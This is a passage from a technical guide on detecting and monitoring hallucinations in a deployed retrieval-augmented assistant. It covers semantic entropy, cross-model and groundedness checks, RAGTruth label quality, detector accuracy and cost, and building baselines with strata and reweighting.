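Each of these errors is a disagreement between the model's answers to two prompts, even if the model would give the same wrong answer every time under the second prompt. The errors also depended on the type of instruction. Of the questions that the same model got wrong under either of two types, it got only 29% to 47% wrong under both. These experiments changed the surrounding instructions but not the question itself, so they are better evidence about edits to a system prompt than about users rephrasing a question.

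In a busy service, users supply the different wordings. The monitor can group similar questions from its logs and compare the answers the assistant has already given, without generating new ones. Finding questions that should have the same answer is difficult. Two users who ask how to turn off retries may have different versions of the product or different permissions, so different answers can both be correct. The monitor should only compare questions from users with the same version and permissions, which leaves fewer pairs.

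This comparison can also reveal faults that depend on time. If users on Monday read that a setting needs a restart and users on Tuesday read that it doesn't, something has probably changed in the documents, the instructions or the model. Repeating the question ten times on Tuesday could miss the change, because all ten answers could agree.

### What the comparisons cost

The table shows how many language model calls and how many comparisons between two pieces of text are needed to check one answer. It lists them separately because a small entailment model can do the comparisons with much less compute.

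| Comparison | Extra language-model calls | Text pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Claims within an answer that has 8 claims | 1, to split the answer | 28 |
| Each of 8 claims against five repeated answers | 6 | 40 |
| Semantic entropy, ten short answers | 10 | 9 to 45 |
| Semantic entropy, long answer with 8 claims and one question per claim | 33 | 24 to 48 |
| One paraphrase of the question | 2 | 1 |
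| Another user's answer to a similar question | 0 | 1 |
| An answer from a different model | 1 | 1 |

The figures for semantic entropy are ranges because the software compares each new answer with one member of each existing group. Ten answers with the same meaning need only 9 comparisons, while ten with different meanings need 45. Each comparison takes two entailment judgements, one in each direction. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 to make these judgements because it agreed well with human raters. With a model like that, checking one question could take up to 90 calls on top of the ten that generate the answers.

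Measuring semantic entropy on all traffic in the invented deployment would require 100,000 extra answers a day. Measuring it on the daily sample of 500 would require 5,000, which makes it one of the slower checks.

Operators can reduce the number of repetitions. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, estimate the entropy and the uncertainty of that estimate after each new answer, and stop once the uncertainty is small enough, so difficult questions get more answers than easy ones. Their method matched the original method's accuracy with 59% as many answers on average, or about six instead of ten. It relies heavily on the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, so an operator whose provider returns only text shouldn't expect the full reduction.

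### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually report the accuracy of these scores as an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the wording instead of the meaning. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and they answered mostly factual questions in one sentence without supporting documents.

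Later tests have been less favourable. In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) used 7,617 questions from seven datasets and found an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy and about 0.58 for checks modelled on SelfCheckGPT. They then trained a classifier on 31 measurements, including semantic entropy, agreement between answers to the original question and a paraphrase, and agreement between a direct answer and one reasoned step by step. The classifier reached 0.812 with 28 to 30 calls per question, and a version with five calls reached 0.780.

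These figures probably overstate the gain from combining measurements. When Bera and colleagues evaluated the classifier within each dataset separately, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, averaging about 0.63. The share of wrong answers differed greatly between datasets, from 27% to 85%, so part of the classifier's combined score may come from recognising which dataset a question came from, although it also had much less data to learn from in the separate tests. All of the answers came from one model, Mistral-7B. The labels are also weak, because an answer counted as correct if its numerical representation was close enough to that of a reference answer. This can misjudge an answer that differs from the reference by one important word.

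Cherif compared six methods on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The consistency check, using five repeated answers, reached 0.638. Self-evaluation, in which a model assesses its own answer, did better at 0.688. Semantic entropy gave correct answers higher scores than false ones, the reverse of what it should do. Models this small may behave differently from those in most products, but the result is a good reason to test on labelled examples whether higher scores indicate false answers before using a score to trigger an alarm.

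Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, also found that the accuracy of individual scores varied widely between models and datasets. They combine several scores and limit how often the combination flags correct answers. The method starts from a set of questions that the model reliably answers correctly. For each score, it then computes

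p = (1 + number of these questions with a score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of these questions)

If 4 out of 999 such questions have a semantic entropy at least as high as the new question's, p is 5/1000, or 0.005. With three scores and a limit of 10% on false flags, the method flags an answer if the smallest p is below about 0.018, the second smallest is below 0.036, or all three are below 0.055. A small safety margin makes the real thresholds slightly stricter. The limit applies only while new questions resemble the original set. The method flags only unusually high disagreement, so it will pass a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

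### Confident errors that repeat

The main objection to all of these scores is that they miss errors the model repeats, a limitation Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge for semantic entropy. How much this matters for a monitor depends on how common such errors are.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues studied questions that a model could answer correctly but got wrong when the prompt changed. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations still fell on the confident side of the threshold. They also tested ways of withholding uncertain answers, and the one based on the diversity of repeated answers missed the most hallucinations.

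Some of the errors also recurred under different wordings. One prompt imitated a child asking for help with a school project, and another described two students in a test. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the confident errors under the two prompts overlapped by 7% to 27%, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 3% to 11% for hallucinations picked at random. The researchers conclude that the confident errors are systematic. This is partly right, since they recur more often than chance would explain, but even where the overlap was highest, about three quarters of the questions with a confident error had one under only one of the two prompts.

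The later *HACK* paper repeated the measurement with more natural prompts and found that 9% to 43% of hallucinations were highly certain. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, for example, the share was 11% for Mistral on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 31% for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral on Natural Questions, a set based on Google searches. These percentages cover only hallucinations about facts the model knew, and exclude errors it made because it had never learned the answer. If a model errs on 10% of the questions whose answers it knows, and 20% of those errors are highly certain, it gives a confident wrong answer to 2% of those questions.

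The two papers share a lead author, most of their method, and the same models and datasets, so they don't independently confirm each other. The models were versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and they gave short trivia answers, so the percentages are a poor estimate for a larger assistant that writes paragraphs from supplied documents. Still, there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear in such an assistant. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma was at least as certain of its hallucinations as the 9-billion-parameter one, and training to follow instructions, which nearly all deployed assistants receive, made certainty a worse guide to accuracy.

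Chakrabarti found a related weakness inside long answers. When a model made several false claims in a row, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims than on the first. In the 8-billion-parameter model, for example, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. The later claims were also almost four times as numerous (10,900 compared with 2,858). Chakrabarti's explanation is that the model is uncertain when it makes up the first claim but then treats it as settled, which makes the next sentences easy to predict.

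This result covers only Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A language model with web search labeled which claims were false, and no person checked a sample of its labels. Chakrabarti doesn't report comparing detectors, so it is unknown how many follow-on claims a given threshold would miss. If the pattern holds more widely, a monitor should record the highest entropy among an answer's claims as well as the average. An answer with one uncertain claim followed by four confident ones has a low average entropy, even though the error may have begun with the first claim.

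Unanswerable questions are a particular concern for product assistants, because users may ask for a setting that the product lacks. Bera and colleagues found that Mistral-7B consistently made up answers to unanswerable questions instead of declining, and showed no uncertainty. Even their combined classifier scored only 0.563 on SQuAD 2.0, a dataset that includes questions its source text can't answer. A lookup would catch an invented setting name, which fits Chakrabarti's conclusion that detectors working from outputs alone need some reference outside the model.

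### Comparing with a different model

One reply to the objection is to ask a second model the same question. If a model always recommends `export.retry_disable`, comparing its answers with each other will show no contradiction, but another model may well give a different answer. This check requires only one extra answer and one comparison between two texts, and it works as long as the two models don't make the same mistakes.

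In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues took questions that two models both knew and compared which ones each model got wrong after a change of prompt. The overlap was between 0.09 and 0.16, where 1 means that both models failed on exactly the same questions. The paper describes this as a share of all the questions that both models knew, which can't be right for TriviaQA, where each model failed on only about 4% to 6% of the questions it knew. It is more likely a share of the questions that at least one model got wrong.

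On that reading, a second model would usually expose the first model's error. But the errors still overlap more than the roughly 0.02 to 0.07 expected if the models failed independently at the rates in the paper. Some of the excess may come from ambiguous questions or incorrect reference answers. The observed overlap also includes questions that both models got wrong with different answers, which a comparison would still catch. It does not cover facts that neither model knew.

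The evidence on invented software packages is less encouraging, because Churilov's test showed that models from different companies can invent the same names. Comparing two models' answers would miss an invented name only if both models gave it for the same request, and the test didn't measure how often that happens.

A second model is also a weak check on faults outside the model, such as errors in document search. Both models need the company's documents to answer questions about a private product. If the search gives them the same wrong page, both may repeat the error, and their agreement will make it look well supported. The operator can reduce this overlap by running a separate search for the second model or giving it pages from an earlier copy of the index.

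Disagreement between the assistant and a second model doesn't show which one is wrong, and a weak second model will disagree often. This is tolerable for monitoring, which tracks changes in the rate of disagreement. But the second model has to stay the same, because an update by its provider may shift the rate even if the assistant hasn't changed.

### Watching for falls as well as rises

A second option is to raise an alarm when disagreement falls as well as when it rises. This idea is inferred from how the scores work, and the studies in this section don't test it on a live system. Suppose the ten answers about retries used to split into groups of 5, 3 and 2, with a semantic entropy of 1.03. A faulty page then enters the document index, and all ten answers recommend `export.retry_disable`. The score drops to 0, which a monitor that flags only high scores would record as an improvement.

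Some of the accuracy results suggest that low disagreement can accompany errors. In Cherif's test, wrong answers usually had lower semantic entropy than correct ones. Bera and colleagues found the same pattern with a related score, cluster entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.28. However, both studies compared questions at one point in time, while a monitor compares the same service at different times.

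The method can't detect every fault of this type, because the score can only fall if the answers used to vary. If the assistant always said, correctly, that retries can't be turned off, and now always says that they can, the score is 0 both before and after the fault.

The fall may also be too small to see in an average. Suppose the faulty page affects 40 of the 500 daily questions in one product area, and those 40 used to score 1.03 each. The area's average then falls by about 0.08 nats. If the monitor samples 25 answers a day and scores typically differ from their average by 0.5, chance alone moves the daily average by about 0.1. The fall would be easier to see with probe prompts, fixed questions that the monitor sends at intervals, because it can compare each question's score with that question's history. But this works only if one of the probe prompts happens to cover retries.

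The rate of contradictions can also fall for harmless reasons. Answers agree more when the documentation improves, the temperature is lower, a cache returns stored answers, or the assistant declines more questions in the same words. A rise can be misleading too, because retrieval can make answers vary more while reducing hallucinations overall, as in the experiments by Ganesh and colleagues.

A rise or fall in disagreement is therefore a reason to check the answers against a source outside the model, such as the list of settings or the manual. If disagreement falls in one product area while a single name that isn't on the list appears more often in the answers there, better documentation is unlikely to be the cause.

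## Measuring departure from the supplied context

Many assistants search a company's documents for each question and add the pages they find to the model's prompt. A groundedness check compares the answer with those pages. Like a lookup, it can catch a false answer even when the model gives it to every user, but it can also test claims that no list covers, such as whether a new setting needs a restart.

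### Scoring an answer claim by claim

The check has five steps.

1. Log the exact context that the model received.
2. Split the answer into single claims.
3. Find the passages that bear on each claim.
4. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the context.
5. Combine the labels into a score for the answer.

Suppose a user of the invented deployment asks how the product retries failed exports and when a new batch size applies. The search finds two passages. Passage A says that a failed export retries up to 5 times, with the first retry after 30 seconds. Passage B says that a new batch size takes effect after a restart. The assistant's answer contains four claims.

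| Claim in the answer | Relevant passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A failed export retries up to 5 times | A | Supported |
| The first retry starts after 30 seconds | A | Supported |
| A new batch size takes effect immediately | B | Contradicted |
| Administrators get an email after the last retry | None | Absent |

A claim counts as unsupported if the context contradicts it or doesn't contain it. Two of the answer's four claims are unsupported, so it scores 1 on "any unsupported claim" and 0.5 on "share of unsupported claims".

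The log has to store the retrieved text itself, because the same search may return different pages next week. The operator also has to decide whether the user's question counts as evidence. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) counts it, which makes sense for its coding tasks because the request defines what the code should do. In a help desk, the same rule would make `export.retry_disable` look supported whenever a user mentioned it first.

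*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses a language model for steps 2 to 4 and a fixed rule for step 5, which flags the whole answer if any claim is unsupported. The model that splits the answer into claims doesn't see the context, so the documents can't influence how it words them. The software then compares each claim with overlapping 25-sentence windows of the context. A claim counts as contradicted if any window contradicts it, and as supported if at least one window supports it and none contradicts it.

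Some claims need evidence from several parts of the context. In an example by Yu and colleagues, an answer says that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. One sentence of the policy limits the extension to the free trial, another limits it to verified new users, and a third gives its length. No small window contains all three, so the software compares each claim with the whole context in a second pass. On one dataset, this pass raised the share of hallucinated answers the software caught from 65.5% to 71.8%. On a larger dataset, it made no overall difference.

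### Two series from the same labels

The two scores can react very differently to a fault. Suppose the monitor checks 25 answers a day from one product area, each with four claims, and normally finds no unsupported claims. One day the search returns nothing for 5 questions, and the model makes up all four claims in each of those answers. On another day, an edit to the system prompt causes the model to add one invented claim to 20 of the 25 answers.

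| Fault | Answers with any unsupported claim | Share of unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers entirely made up | 5 of 25, or 20% | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| One invented claim in each of 20 answers | 20 of 25, or 80% | 20 of 100, or 20% |

Tracking only the share of claims doesn't distinguish these faults. Tracking only affected answers would show almost no change if answers that already had one false claim began to have four.

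Longer answers also raise the first series. If each claim has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, the chance that an answer contains at least one unsupported claim is 7.8% for 4 claims and 21.5% for 12. A new model that writes longer answers could therefore trigger an alarm even though its claims are just as reliable. The share of unsupported claims would stay at 2% on average, but adding supported claims to an answer lowers its share even when an unsupported claim remains. The monitor should record both scores and the number of claims.

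Refusals need their own count here too. An answer such as "I can't find that in the documentation" may contain no claims about the product. The share is then undefined, and the software shouldn't record it as 0.

### RAGTruth, the common test data

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAGTruth*, the dataset researchers usually use to test these detectors. They gave 2,965 prompts with supporting text to six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and collected 17,790 answers. The tasks were to answer everyday questions from web passages, summarise news articles, and describe businesses from structured records. Two people independently marked the unsupported words in each answer, and a third reviewed large disagreements. The first two agreed on whether an answer contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases, and on the exact words in 78.8%.

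Hallucinations appeared in 43.1% of the answers overall, with rates from about 14% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 66% for Mistral-7B. A true statement counts as a hallucination if the context doesn't contain it, although the dataset marks such cases so that users can treat them differently. In question answering and summarisation, hallucinations were more common towards the end of the answer, so a monitor that checks only the opening sentences to save money would miss many of them.

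Tests on RAGTruth usually report precision, the share of flagged answers that really contain a hallucination, and recall, the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

RAGTruth is still in use. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests its detector on 900 RAGTruth answers for each of the three tasks. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses RAGTruth to test alarms that react to individual words while the model is still writing. The section "Setting alarms on deviations from the baseline" covers this method.

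Later work found many hallucinations that the original annotators had missed. Yu and colleagues recount that a company called Blue Guardrails had reviewers re-annotate 408 answers, which raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then re-checked almost the whole test set and found 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers as the original annotators had. One summary listed 100 passengers and 5 crew as affected by an illness, when the article listed 95 passengers and 5 crew.

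A detector trained on incomplete labels may learn to miss the same errors the annotators missed. LettuceDetect, a small open classifier trained on RAGTruth, has an F1 of 0.79 on the original labels. It caught 55% of hallucinated answers under the new labels by Yu and colleagues, and 23% under the Blue Guardrails labels. Yu and colleagues developed a competing detector, and they reviewed only the answers on which a language model disagreed with the original labels, so their dataset may favour detectors built on language models. But Blue Guardrails produced its labels separately, and LettuceDetect missed an even larger share of the hallucinated answers there.

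Detectors trained on RAGTruth also transfer poorly to other material. Kovács and colleagues tested LettuceDetect on answers containing program code and measured an F1 of 0.17 for the overlap between the text it marked and the actual errors. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors that read a model's internal calculations did no better than chance on other datasets.

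### Accuracy, cost and typical mistakes

Operators can choose among three main kinds of detector. A small trained classifier such as LettuceDetect reads the context and answer together and marks unsupported words. An entailment model compares claims with passages, as in the contradiction check. A judge model is a general language model instructed to find unsupported claims, either in a single request or through a longer procedure such as RT4CHART.

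*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compares several detectors on TRIVIA+, a new dataset of 3,224 human-labeled answers. Its contexts average 9,300 characters and reach 94,000, while the longest in the question-answering part of RAGTruth has 2,800. The table combines some of these results with those of Yu and colleagues, but scores on different datasets aren't directly comparable.

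| Detector | Test data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, a trained classifier | RAGTruth, relabelled by Yu and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Vectara's commercial consistency scorer | Same | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | Same | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | Same | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Mistral-7B, trained as a detector | TRIVIA+ | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | TRIVIA+ | 0.60 | 0.82 |

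On the relabelled RAGTruth data, the classifier missed many hallucinations but was usually right when it flagged one. The procedures based on language models caught nearly all of them but raised more false flags. The judge on TRIVIA+ also wrongly flagged about 29% of sound answers, a rate calculated from its precision, recall and accuracy. If it performed the same way on the invented deployment's daily sample of 500 answers, it would catch about 8 of the 10 hallucinations and wrongly flag about 142 of the 490 sound answers. A documentation assistant may be easier to check, because Chen and colleagues chose questions on which a model's answer looked very different from the reference answer. "Building a baseline of normal outputs" explains how to correct a flag rate for these errors.

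The choice of judge also affects the flag rate. The two RT4CHART rows in the table cover the same answers, but their precision and recall imply that the version with GLM-4.7 flagged about 27% more of them. The judge therefore has to stay the same, like the second model in a contradiction check.

Long contexts make every detector less accurate. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000. The trained Mistral model's F1 fell further, from 0.73 to 0.50. People also find the task hard. After two rounds of training, individual annotators labelled about 77% of examples correctly, so the researchers collected several labels for each answer.

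Entailment models take little compute to run but can be poor at detecting subtle errors. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested a standard entailment model on HaluEval, a set of correct answers and plausible false ones. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of the false answers, the model also flagged every correct answer. A combination of two entailment models flagged 57% of the correct answers.

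An operator whose assistant writes commands or scripts should put those answers in their own stratum, because detectors built to check text against documents can fail on code. Kovács and colleagues tested four such detectors (HHEM, Lynx, Granite Guardian and MiniCheck) on code answers, half of which contained an error. Their precision was between 0.50 and 0.53, so a flagged answer was hardly more likely to contain an error than one picked at random. MiniCheck had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50, which means it flagged practically every answer. Large judge models often marked correct new code as unsupported because it wasn't in the files they had been given.

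Kovács and colleagues trained a better detector with two billion parameters, but they tested it mostly on small mistakes that a language model had inserted into correct answers. On whole answers, the detector had an F1 of 0.98 for software documentation with inserted errors and 0.82 for RAGTruth, where the errors arose naturally. The tasks also differ, which may explain part of the gap, but Chen and colleagues found a similar one. Their trained detector scored 0.996 on HaluEval, whose false answers a model wrote on request, and only 0.67 on RAGTruth questions. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch natural errors if it was measured on inserted ones.

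A small classifier can run on the operator's own hardware and needs only one pass over each answer. RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini cost about 1 cent per answer, which would be about $5 a day for a sample of 500 and about $104 for all 10,000. Operators can save money by sending only some answers to an expensive detector. Cherif reports that such routing cut costs by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of quality. The log should record which detector scored each answer, because changing the routing can also change the flag rate.

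The hardest errors for RT4CHART to catch are changes in certainty. If a manual says that a restart "may be necessary" and the answer says that it "is necessary", the topic and nearly all the words match. RT4CHART can also flag correct answers when the retrieved passages conflict. For example, if the search returns pages about versions 3 and 4 of a product, a correct answer about version 4 may contradict the page about version 3.

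### Why similarity is a weak substitute

Measuring how similar the answer is to the context takes less computation. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor then calculates one similarity score for the answer and its closest passage.

This mainly measures whether the two texts are about the same thing. If the manual says failed exports retry up to 5 times and the answer says 50, every other word can still match. In a RAGTruth example, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's answer gives 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures. The answer's topic and wording closely follow the source, and a program that searched the source for 20 and 32 would find both numbers.

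*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether embeddings preserve differences between numbers. Thirteen embedding models were given questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers, which are common in settings such as timeouts and port numbers. The test used invented financial sentences and compared answers with questions instead of source documents, so it is indirect evidence about groundedness.

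Sinha measured groundedness with a score that combined embedding similarity, an entailment score and a word-by-word comparison. On RAGTruth, a threshold low enough to catch about 95% of hallucinations also flagged 88% of sound answers. That target is demanding for any detector, but a looser one didn't help much. On HaluEval, GPT-4o mini caught 67% of the false answers and flagged 7% of the correct ones. Sinha estimates that embeddings would flag about 78% of correct answers at the same catch rate.

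Similarity is much better at detecting a change of subject. When Sinha swapped answers between questions, the combined score caught about 96% of the swaps and flagged no correct answers. A monitor can therefore use similarity between the question and the retrieved passages to look for irrelevant search results.

### Four faults behind an unsupported answer

An unsupported claim can come from the search, the software that assembles the prompt, or the model. To help find the fault, an engineer can use the log to answer four questions in order.

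1. Did the search return any text?
2. Did that text contain the answer to the user's question?
3. Did the relevant part reach the model?
4. Did the model's answer agree with it?

The first question answered "no" points to the fault. The table lists the fields to check for each question and the claim labels each fault is likely to produce. These patterns are inferred from how such systems work, not from a study of real incidents, so an operator should test them by causing each fault in a copy of the system.

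| Fault | Fields to log | Likely claim labels |
|---|---|---|
| Search returned nothing | Search status, number of passages | All absent, or no claims if the assistant declines |
| Search returned the wrong passage | Search query, passage identifiers, product version, relevance scores | Supported if the answer follows the passage, absent if the model answers from memory |
| Software cut off the context | Text length before and after assembly, full final prompt | Absent, mainly when the context is long |
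| Model ignored a good passage | Full final prompt, versions of the model and instructions | Contradicted or absent |

When a search returns nothing, its status shows whether it failed or ran normally and found no match. The monitor should count these cases separately instead of relying on a detector. With no context, every claim is absent by definition, even if the model correctly remembers the answer. Detectors can't easily judge whether the claims are true instead, because all the detectors in *RAGognizer* (2026) became much less accurate when the prompt contained no context.

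A wrong passage is harder to notice because the groundedness score may not change. If the search returns the version 3 page for a user of version 4, and the model repeats it accurately, the page supports every claim. The monitor has to compare the page's version with the user's. A fall in relevance scores is another warning sign, though two pages about different versions of the same feature may score almost equally.

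The log should record the context both as the search returned it and as the model received it, so that engineers can find cut-off text. Suppose the search finds the right page but the software removes the last third to fit a length limit. A detector that reads the full page may label a lucky guess as supported, and the engineer will think the model received the evidence. If the detector has a shorter limit than the assistant, it may instead label a supported answer as unsupported. Kovács and colleagues had to add missing definitions to their test contexts because correct function names would otherwise have looked invented. One of their detectors could read about 8,000 tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word) and another about 33,000, so the log should also record whether the detector received the full context.

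If the relevant passage is in the final prompt and the answer still departs from it, the model or its instructions are probably at fault. Yu and colleagues found a case in which an article named a plaintiff as "Joe Doe" but the model wrote "John Doe", probably because that placeholder is far more common in its training data. A sudden rise in such errors right after a model upgrade, with no change in the search results, would be strong evidence that the upgrade caused it.

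### Answers that agree with a false document

An answer that repeats a false document gets a perfect groundedness score. Suppose the manual still lists a restart as necessary after changing the batch size, but the latest release applies the change immediately. An assistant that repeats the manual makes no unsupported claims, but it misleads every user who asks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Chen and colleagues also assume that the context is accurate.

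A groundedness score can improve while the answers get worse. Suppose 40 users a day ask about batch sizes, and the page supplied to the model is outdated. The model repeats the page's wrong answer to 30 of them and gives the other 10 the correct answer from memory. A groundedness check flags those 10 answers. An engineer then changes the instructions so that the model follows the documents more closely. The flags disappear, and all 40 users get the wrong answer.

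Comparing the groundedness check with a lookup can expose some of these errors. If an answer recommends `export.retry_disable`, the context supports it, and the product's list of settings doesn't contain it, the false name probably came from a document. The passage identifier shows which document to correct. The comparison doesn't work for claims that no list covers, such as the restart, but the monitor can at least flag pages last updated before the release they describe.

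After someone corrects a page, the operator can also find every stored answer that relied on the old version and score it again using the new one. Claims that change from supported to contradicted show which users received false information, and their dates show how long the error went unnoticed.

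## Building a baseline of normal outputs

The lookup, contradiction and groundedness checks give each answer a score or a flag, but operators also need a baseline to judge whether a day's results are unusual. In the invented deployment, a detector flags about 454 of 10,000 answers on a normal day. Without a baseline, operators who see 510 flags can't tell whether the cause is a fault or heavier Monday traffic.

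There is little official guidance on building a baseline. In the NIST report on monitoring deployed AI systems (March 2026), Rao and colleagues list setting baselines and thresholds as a gap. People at NIST's workshops asked whether anyone had established baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a fix if a score moved too far. The report doesn't give a method for choosing baselines or thresholds. It also lists missing ground truth as a barrier, because correct labels for live answers are often late, expensive or unavailable.

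NIST gathered this evidence at three online workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 people from its AI consortium. These add up to 216, but the report gives a total of over 250. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. NIST staff sorted the quotations and excerpts from 87 papers into themes. This is good evidence that practitioners find baselines difficult, but it doesn't show how many organisations have a baseline or which methods work.

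### Setting one up

The procedure below combines ordinary quality control with recent research on language models.

1. Choose the scores to track.
2. Log the version of everything that can change a score: the model, its instructions, the document index and the detector.
3. Choose a reference period.
4. Divide the traffic into strata.
5. Estimate the usual level and spread of each score in each stratum.
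6. Decide in advance what will justify replacing the baseline.

Choosing scores involves a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth. A narrow score, such as the share of setting names in the outputs that are missing from the product's list, reacts strongly to one kind of fault and misses the rest, while a broad score reacts weakly to many kinds of change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this trade-off with software that continually updates its estimate of what has changed. On three datasets, one of them from a medical note-taking assistant, the software found changes faster than fixed scores did at the same rate of false alarms. But it looks for any change, including harmless ones, so a monitor for hallucinations still needs some scores that measure errors. The monitor should also track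 refusals, answer length and failed lookups, since these can affect the other scores.

The team needs the version log because a baseline describes one configuration of the system. If the team rebuilt the document index halfway through the reference period, the data come from two configurations, and an average over both may fit neither.

A reference period should cover whole weeks and contain no version changes or known incidents. Four weeks is a reasonable minimum for daily rates, because an estimate of their standard deviation is typically off by about 14% with 28 days of data, compared with 29% with seven.

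Zhou and colleagues kept false alarms under control with as few as 30 reference outputs, which had to be separate from the outputs being monitored. Thirty outputs are far too few to measure a rare error. If 2% of answers contain hallucinations, a set of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a newly deployed system has little history. Its team can start with answers from a staff pilot but should treat that baseline as provisional, because staff and customers ask different questions.

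### Dividing traffic into strata

As the invented deployment showed, a fault in one product area can multiply that area's errors by four or more while barely changing the total. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,498 assistant answers on six topics. Li lowered answer quality on only one topic, in a way that a cheap judge model couldn't detect, and had a stronger judge check some of the answers. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected a mild drop in quality, even when the stronger judge checked 30% of the answers. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same number of checks.

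But finer strata contain less data. Twenty product areas, five prompt types and three languages make 300 strata, which average 33 answers a day each and, at the normal flag rate, one or two flags. It is usually better to monitor product areas and prompt types separately than to monitor every combination, and to merge small strata that behave alike.

The software should assign each question to a stratum using only information available before the model answered. Suppose one stratum is instead defined as "answers that recommend a setting". If a fault makes the assistant recommend settings more often, it adds many answers to the stratum along with the new errors, so the stratum's error rate may hardly change.

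### Live traffic and probe prompts

A baseline can come from live traffic or from probe prompts. Live traffic shows what users receive, but the mix of questions changes. Suppose the detector flags 3% of answers to simple questions and 11% of answers to difficult ones. If 80% of questions are simple, the overall flag rate is 4.6%. If a new product launch reduces that share to 60%, the flag rate rises to 6.2%, even though the assistant answers both kinds of question as well as before.

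Reweighting removes this effect. The monitor measures the flag rate in each stratum and combines the rates using the traffic mix of the reference period:

reweighted flag rate = Σ wₖ rₖ

where wₖ is stratum k's share of traffic in the reference period and rₖ is its flag rate today. In the example, this gives 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 11% = 4.6%, the same as before.

The reweighted rate becomes noisier when a stratum shrinks. If difficult questions fall from 2,000 a day to 200, those 200 still carry 20% of the weight, and the standard deviation of the reweighted rate rises from about 0.2 to about 0.5 percentage points. A new product area has no weight, so it needs its own chart. Reweighting also can't correct for changes within a stratum, such as harder questions about the same product. Users did receive more flagged answers after the launch, so the monitor should show the ordinary rate next to the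 reweighted one.

Probe prompts avoid the problem because the questions never change. Each can also have an expert-checked answer, which gives the monitor some ground truth. The software should send probes through the whole system, including the document search, and bypass any cache of stored answers. It also has to keep them out of the live statistics. Someone must update the expected answers when the product changes, or a correct new answer will look like an error.

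Probes have narrow coverage. Suppose a fault affects 8% of the questions in one product area, and the monitor has ten probes there, chosen at random from real questions. The chance that the fault affects at least one probe is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. The monitor will usually miss a fault in a rare feature. Probes are therefore better for confirming that the system has changed, or for noticing that a provider has replaced the model (see "What monitoring has found in deployed systems"), than for finding every fault.

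### How much normal scores vary

The binomial formula gives the standard deviation of a count if every answer has the same, independent chance of receiving a flag. For n answers and a flag rate f, it is

√(n f (1 − f))

With 10,000 answers and a flag rate of 4.54%, the result is about 21 flags. Real counts usually vary more than this.

Normal outputs may differ by time of day and day of the week, because users may ask different questions at weekends and the model itself may vary. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent the same physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. Its average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no long-term trend. Daily and weekly patterns accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, and the periodic part of the score covered a range of 0.14. They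 suspect that the provider takes shortcuts when its servers are busy, but they couldn't check this.

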